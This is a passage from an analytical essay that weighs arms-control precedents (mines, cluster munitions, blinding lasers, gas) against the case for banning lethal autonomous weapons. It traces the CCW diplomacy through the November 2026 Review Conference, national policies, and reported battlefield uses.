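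Other countries keep supplying cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines in November 2024. Russia has used North Korean cluster munitions in attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reports that Türkiye asked Washington in 2026 for permission to transfer tens of thousands of American-made cluster munitions from its old stocks. Türkiye never joined the convention, but it had declared that it would not transfer such weapons, according to the Turkish news site Bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD'den izin istedi* (2026). Sharkey hoped that the treaties would come to influence countries outside them. Türkiye's declaration suggests that they did for a while, but its later request suggests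 that this influence fades easily.

Members of the cluster munition convention have behaved much better. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country after it joined. Forty-two members have finished destroying their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Some countries probably had no need of the weapon when they joined, which makes their record weaker evidence that states can refuse a useful one. But the early signatories included former users and producers, and some of the destroyed munitions would have been worth keeping.

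### When members feel threatened

A ban faces a harder test when a member wants the weapon back. Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in March 2025. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) described this as the first time a state had left a humanitarian disarmament convention. Forty-seven countries condemned the decision, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*, but Lithuania did not reverse it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have now left the mine treaty, citing the "security situation in our region". That treaty has 162 members, down from 166, after those five left and Lebanon joined.

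Finland and Poland joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012, the year of Sharkey's article. Both now plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the mine treaty delays a withdrawal by a country at war until the war ends. Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. The Monitor's researchers found that Ukraine has also been using mines. Earlier reports had placed Ukrainian mines around the city of Izium in 2022, and Ukraine was still investigating those reports when Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) appeared.

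Ukraine used mines despite having ratified a treaty against them, which bears on the question Sharkey left open about states in danger of losing a war. This is one case, and Ukraine was fighting an invader that had never joined the treaty and was laying mines on a large scale. But a ban on autonomous weapons would matter most in roughly that situation.

The five countries that left did so openly and gave the required six months' notice, which is better than cheating. Their neighbours had time to react, and Poland and Finland still have to build up production. A country leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons might need much less time to field them. If it already owned armed drones with human operators, it might only have to install new software.

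### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the only pre-emptive ban among Sharkey's precedents, as states agreed to it before the weapon was in wide use. It is also the only one of the three that the United States, Russia and China all joined. States negotiated it by consensus inside the CCW, and Human Rights Watch (2015) therefore proposed the process as a model for autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter had made a similar case on Duck of Minerva, adding that several countries had invested in blinding lasers and that the weapon had considerable military value. Her other example was the expanding "dum-dum" bullet, which Britain had fired in colonial wars but which the Hague conference of 1899 banned before it spread further.

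Some of Carpenter's readers were unconvinced. One noted that the protocol prohibits only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. Accidental blinding by a laser built for another purpose doesn't break the rule, so armies could keep the lasers they use to measure range and mark targets. Another reader wrote that the Pentagon had drafted the text itself. Blog comments are weak evidence about a negotiation, but Anderson and Waxman also report that Pentagon lawyers turned down proposed blinding lasers in the 1990s. The United States seems to have given up a weapon it had largely decided against. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* also points out the oddity that a laser that burns a person to death remains lawful if the army using it obeys the other laws of war.

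The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that autonomous weapons need new regulation but thought that Human Rights Watch had overlooked crucial differences between them and blinding lasers. They disagreed partly about timing. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* described fully autonomous weapons as years away, while Crootof had already published an article that year called *The Killer Robots Are Here*. As with the Harpy, who is right depends on how such weapons are defined, but a ban is no longer pre-emptive if the weapons it covers are in service.

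Autonomy also has broader military uses than blinding lasers. An army that gives up blinding lasers loses one way of disabling people, whereas autonomy can be used to control almost any weapon, from a sea mine to a fighter aircraft. A ban as narrow as the laser protocol would therefore leave most uses of autonomy unrestricted. Negotiators could write such a ban for robots that hunt people, and the great powers might even join it if they had little interest in those robots.

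The reasons for a ban can also become outdated. Another post on Just Security notes that doctors are getting better at treating blindness, and criticises the ICRC for having argued that nobody recovers from it. Sharkey's argument about distinction could become outdated in the same way.

### Submarines, aircraft and poison gas

Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that many people consider the mine ban a success, but call it "very much the exception rather than the rule". They argue from history that when a weapon gives one side a great advantage, others gradually adopt it. A century ago critics condemned submarines and military aircraft as a dishonourable way to kill from a safe distance, much as critics now condemn drones. The prohibitions on those earlier weapons eroded. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, yet aircraft bombed cities in the First World War.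 In the 1930s the naval powers agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but German and American submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the Second World War.

Anderson and Waxman say that what survives in such cases is rules about how to use the weapon. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws a similar lesson from mines. It uses the CCW's 1996 rules on using mines as its model, rather than the full ban that followed. Supporters of a ban would reply that they left the CCW because they thought those rules were too weak.

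Anderson and Waxman grant that the ban on poison gas has held with "very considerable effectiveness". An 1899 agreement against gas shells did not stop Germany from releasing chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and states prohibited gas in war again in 1925. Iraq used it in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s, but the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War left large stocks almost untouched. Nazi Germany never used its nerve gas in battle, even as it was being defeated.

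Germany held back from using its gas weapons against enemy forces in the Second World War, even when its survival was at stake. This is a real difficulty for Sharkey's prediction that military necessity will decide what states do unless development is explicitly banned. Germany's reasons were probably not moral, however, as both sides expected retaliation in kind. The case is evidence that enemies can refrain from using a weapon they own, but not that they will refrain from developing it, which is what Sharkey wanted.

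### What makes a ban hold

With so few cases, any list of conditions is partly guesswork, but military value seems to matter most. The great powers could all agree to ban blinding lasers because they had little need of them, but submarines and aircraft were too useful to give up. The value of the same weapon can also change. Finland decided in 2012 that it could do without mines, then reversed that decision in 2025, mainly because of Russia's behaviour. One of Carpenter's readers thought autonomous weapons were too much more useful than lasers or dum-dum bullets for the comparison to hold. That is probably right for weapons that must react in seconds or keep working when the enemy jams their radio link. It is less clear for robots that hunt people in a town, where a remote operator can often do the job.

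A clear definition also helps. Mines and cluster munitions are objects, and negotiators could define them by what sets them off or what they contain. Autonomy is harder to define, but diplomats have agreed on somewhat arbitrary limits before, such as the ten bomblets and four kilograms in the Dublin text and the payload limit on drone exports.

A ban also depends on other countries noticing violations. Mines and unexploded bomblets stay in the ground, and investigators can often tell who made them. Even so, the Cluster Munition Monitor's researchers could not establish who had used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026. Violations would be hardest to notice with autonomous weapons, because a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

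The effect of stigma is harder to judge. Human Rights Watch considers stigma the cluster munition convention's biggest accomplishment, and much of it comes from the victims. Phongsavath Manitong, who lost an arm and his eyesight to a bomblet in Laos at sixteen, now speaks for other survivors. A campaign to ban a weapon before it spreads has few such witnesses. The ban on blinding lasers did not need many, because the injury itself horrifies people. Autonomous weapons cause the same wounds as other weapons, so the stigma would have to attach to how they select their victims. The phrase "killer robots" suggests this is possible, but five members left the mine treaty despite the strong stigma against mines.

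Several of the 42 governments that destroyed their cluster munitions gave up a useful weapon, which refutes the claim that states never do so. That is enough to make autonomous weapons "evitable" in Sharkey's sense. To show that states are likely to refuse them, he would need evidence that these weapons resemble blinding lasers more than submarines, and in military value and visibility they do not. The mine treaty is probably the best guide to what a ban would achieve. Most countries might join and comply for decades, while the strongest armies stayed out and some members left when they felt threatened by a neighbour.

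## What came of the campaign for a ban, and are states refusing these weapons?

Sharkey had been campaigning for three years when he wrote his 2012 article. In September 2009 he founded ICRAC in Sheffield with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wanted governments to discuss a ban on armed autonomous machines and limits on remote-controlled ones. The next year, an ICRAC workshop in Berlin ended with a statement that machines must not decide when to use force and that at least one person must be legally accountable for every such decision. Sharkey left the demand for legal accountability out of his article.

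ICRAC was a small group of academics, and the campaign grew only when larger organisations took up the issue. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012. Its researchers, who had interviewed Sharkey, counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human supervisor if the supervision was so loose that the machine was in effect acting alone. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and several other groups launched Stop Killer Robots in London. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition, ICRAC sat on its steering committee, and Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, became one of the coalition's best-known speakers. In May 2014 he debated Arkin in front of diplomats at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons.

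Sharkey's own influence is therefore easy to show, but there is little sign that his article had much. It went online four months after *Losing Humanity* came out and only weeks before the campaign's launch. The coalition's founders also didn't need Sharkey to tell them to copy the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, because Human Rights Watch had helped run both, and Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, helped found the new one. The coalition's recent paper for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), mentions neither Sharkey nor his article.

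### A narrower demand

At its launch, the coalition wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. By 2019 it wanted a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and let states use the rest only under rules that keep a human in meaningful control. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a similar scheme, which would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects are too unpredictable, and would limit where, when and against what states could use the others.

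The change probably made the demand easier to support. Under two tiers, governments can keep missile defence systems that already fire by themselves and accept conditions on them, instead of arguing about every such system as a total ban would require. The change also brought the coalition's position closer to Sharkey's article, which was about robots that hunt people.

The diplomats' draft does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, the omission Sharkey would have cared about most. Stop Killer Robots complains that governments have not even addressed these weapons, and says that a treaty must prohibit them. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the same prohibition. So a government can support the current draft without agreeing to refuse the kind of warfare Sharkey had in mind.

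### Thirteen years of talks

Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW. They met informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records its history). In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty, in a paper listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Other states blocked the proposal, and the CCW's roughly five-yearly Review Conference also failed to agree on it in 2021. The coalition accused the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage", in a press release on the website of its member UNA-UK.

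In 2023 governments gave the experts the more limited job of drafting the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair wrote a text and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

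The experts finished in early September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons. Anderson and Waxman had called agreement on a definition unattainable, and they seem to have been wrong about that. They could reply that a government gives up little by accepting a definition in a document with no legal force, and that the same governments may dispute the wording once a ban depends on it. That is fair, but governments can at least no longer use the lack of an agreed definition as an excuse.

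Countries outside the CCW can vote on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, whose disarmament committee has passed a resolution on them every year since 2023. The first passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2024 vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 votes in favour in 2025 and 163 in October 2026, the latter in its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

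These majorities are large, but the votes aren't binding, and a vote in favour is weak evidence that a government would sign a treaty. When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and fifteen others abstained, including China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States did neither, although it had told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained, and all four have since left the mine treaty. Governments that feel threatened by Russia seem to be wary of giving up weapons in general.

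### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ended with the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

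Halfway through the week the coalition published its count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Its August paper had given the number as 130, which probably includes countries outside the CCW and statements made elsewhere over the years. Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, in a story that The Express Tribune carried as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

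In a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarises, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also said that nobody has shown that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

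The point about speed is reasonable, since the experts needed three years to draft non-binding elements. But if a government can easily update a rule, it can also easily drop it. The complaint about separate rules applies to every arms treaty, including the CCW's own protocols, some of which the United States has joined. The last argument is close to Arkin's, and it is stronger against a total ban than against the two-tier approach, which would allow autonomous functions that protect civilians.

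Russia mostly fought over procedure and wording. It blocked the opening session in a dispute about the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Delegates met informally all week, then spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

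Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Under the final text, governments are instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted by Deen, says the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" also disappeared at Russia's insistence. The text does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

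Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement. He told AFP that the next two years should be used to work out which weapons the law already forbids and which only need regulating, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". A diplomat from a country that wants a treaty told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

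The diplomat's view seems about right. The United States did not get its five years, or a decision that the instrument would be non-binding. But the majority gained little, because any of the 128 parties can still block the instrument at the end, and Russia has just shown that it will hold up a conference over its agenda. After the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted that it had been hard to find a country willing to preside over the Review Conference.

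### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main reason to stay in the CCW is its membership. The Government of the Netherlands, which chaired the group of experts, notes in a briefing that the CCW includes all the major military powers, unlike some other weapons treaties. Any rule these powers accepted there would apply to the armies most likely to field autonomous weapons, but each power can veto a rule.

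States can start negotiations inside the CCW without consensus. Article 8 of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN must call a conference to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 and says that 66 parties have already declared themselves ready to negotiate on the experts' text. That margin is thin, and some of the 66 might hesitate to override the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. The majority could probably start the talks, but opponents who attended could argue that they still had a veto over the result.

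The other choice is to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did over mines and cluster munitions. Events over cluster munitions followed a similar sequence. In October 2006 Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and the Holy See asked a CCW Review Conference to negotiate a binding treaty, in a paper that Human Rights Watch reprinted as *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. The conference did not agree, and Norway began separate talks a few months later. Four of those six sponsors were among the seven countries that asked for negotiations in November 2026.

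The General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by majority. It used this power to set up the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The drawback is that the states that matter most may not join, as happened with that treaty, which no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

Stop Killer Robots says that starting negotiations matters more than where they are held, and that willing states must go ahead if others refuse. Rauf expects governments to see whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce anything before they decide on a separate process. No government has yet offered to lead one, as Canada and Norway did. A separate process would almost certainly produce a stronger text sooner, and that text could include the prohibition on targeting people. But the countries with serious plans for these weapons would stay out, as Anderson and Waxman predicted.

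The seven proposers could also lose votes by spending another two years trying to win over Russia. As more armies buy autonomous weapons, more governments will have something to lose from a strict treaty, and some of today's 98 supporters may change their minds.

### National policies

No major military power has renounced autonomous weapons, but several have rules about them. The January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack, and a commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, with an exception for supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming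 missiles. Sharkey had feared that military necessity would override restraint, and the directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

Britain said in 2022 that it opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". China told the CCW experts in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined them as machines that nobody can switch off once they have started, which is so narrow that few generals would want one. The words "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" also give Britain and the United States wide discretion. These policies bear out Anderson and Waxman's prediction that governments would all endorse human control but mean different things by it.

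### Use in war

The best-known early case comes from Libya. A panel of UN experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself or that anyone had died that way. In October 2023 the developers of a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, told *New Scientist* that it had, on a small scale, found and attacked vehicles without human help. This evidence is more direct, but the developers had an interest in selling the drone.

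The Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls these weapons "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in "some select instances" in conflict zones, and adds that widespread rollout has not happened. The two accounts are compatible because the Red Cross's definition also covers air defences that have been in service for decades.

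News reports often make autonomous attacks look more common than the evidence supports. Deen's article describes the drones used in Ukraine, Lebanon and Sudan as autonomous weapons and lists strikes on homes, hospitals and aid workers. But a person with a video link may have flown any of those drones, and Deen gives no evidence that any of them selected its own target.

Much of the AI that armies use falls just short of the definition of an autonomous weapon. In Ukraine, an operator often chooses a target on a screen, and software then steers the drone through the last stretch, where Russian jamming would cut the link. These drones fall short of the definition because a person still selects the target. Anderson and Waxman's scout robot example leaves out this solution to jamming. Human selection may not last, because a drone that can follow a chosen vehicle already has much of what it needs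 to search for one itself.

In other cases a person approves the attack but may contribute very little to it. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark thousands of people in Gaza as suspected fighters, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a bombing. The army denied that it used AI to identify fighters and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the report is accurate, the danger Sharkey described can arise without any autonomous weapon. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover such cases, although a strong rule on meaningful human control might. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, spoke in November 2026 of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", a phrase that combines two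 problems that may need different rules.

The limited use of autonomous weapons so far is poor evidence that states are holding back on principle. Ukraine says openly that it wants full autonomy, and the United States has told the CCW that autonomy can protect civilians. Unreliable software and the low cost of human pilots may explain more of the delay than reluctance to let machines kill, and both can change while diplomatic talks continue.
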